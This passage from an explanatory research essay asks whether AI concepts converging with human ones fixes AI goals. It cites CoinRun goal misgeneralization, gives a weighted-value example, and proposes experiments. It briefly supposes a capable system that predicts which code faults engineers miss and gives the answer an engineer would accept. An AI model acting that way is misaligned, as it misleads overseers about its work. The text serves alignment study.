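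Mondorf and colleagues looked inside the models and found that the puzzles were clearly grouped by operation, such as recoloring or moving objects, rather than by the 16 concepts. An independent person had matched 96.75% of the puzzles to the intended concept. The models had formed stable concepts that people would also recognize, but not the ones the designers had in mind. The researchers chose not to test closed models, so the results may understate what the strongest systems can do.

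### Why a shared concept does not settle the goal

Suppose that a network represents each situation in CoinRun by two numbers, *f*₁ for whether there is a coin and *f*₂ for whether this is the right-hand edge. Both are human concepts, and the network detects both perfectly. Suppose also that it values a situation as a weighted sum:

*V*(*x*) = *w*₁ *f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂ *f*₂(*x*)

| Weights (coin, edge) | Coin at the right-hand edge | Coin on a ledge | Right-hand edge without a coin |
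|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½, ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 2, −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

All four networks represent every situation identically, so any measure of similarity between representations would give them a perfect score, even though their goals are very different. Training on ordinary levels fixes only the sum of the two weights, and the network's inductive bias determines how that sum is divided between them. Evidence that a network has the concept "coin" is evidence about *f*₁ but not about *w*₁.

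Real networks show the same separation. In CoinRun, the critic tracked the end wall, but the agent ran straight through it. The agent's proxy, moving right, is itself an ordinary human concept, so full convergence on human concepts would not have prevented the failure.

Greater capability can also make proxies more available. A system that understands code well enough to recognize subtle faults can probably predict which of them an engineer would miss. It then has both the intended concept and a proxy for it, which is to give the answer the engineer would give.

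Convergence would still help. If agents mostly act on concepts that people also have, an observer is more likely to include the right one among the candidates, and a test that separates it from its rivals is easier to design. Convergence could also make an intended goal easier to teach. In the work on networks with several heads, one label was sometimes enough to choose the right concept once the network had formed it. *Convergence of abstractions*, which describes a research agenda, gives this as a reason to study convergence. If a system's model of the world accurately represents human values, developers could build a relatively simple mechanism that selects that representation as the system's goal. Selecting the representation is a separate step from forming it, and the agenda describes the whole idea as far from a sufficient plan for safety.

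### Results that would change the balance

The case for divergence in applying concepts would weaken considerably if people who defined the 32 concepts correctly failed the other tasks about as often as the models did. Repeating the tests with current models would also help, especially if their errors fell to the human rate on examples chosen to be unusual. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) shows how to make such tests stricter. The researchers had models state the rule behind each answer and judged the rules by hand, so a correct grid produced by the wrong rule would not count as evidence of the intended concept. For comparison, they also judged rules that people had given in an earlier study, but that study had collected rules only for correctly solved puzzles.

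The case for convergence would weaken if agreement with people stopped rising with capability on difficult cases. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 similarity judgments from each of 77 language models to compare with human data. Adding objects on which an earlier model and people disagreed, such as the empty cages, to this comparison would show whether stronger models agree with people about those objects too or only match them better on typical ones.

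Neither kind of result would settle the question about goals. To do that, researchers would need to train agents whose representations match human ones to different degrees, on a task where the intended goal and a proxy earn the same reward. They would then test the agents where the two goals call for different behavior. If agents with more human-like representations chose the intended goal more often, without extra examples favoring it, convergence would reduce the risk of hidden divergence in goals. Convergence would not reduce that risk if those agents recognized the coin perfectly but ran past it as often as the others did.
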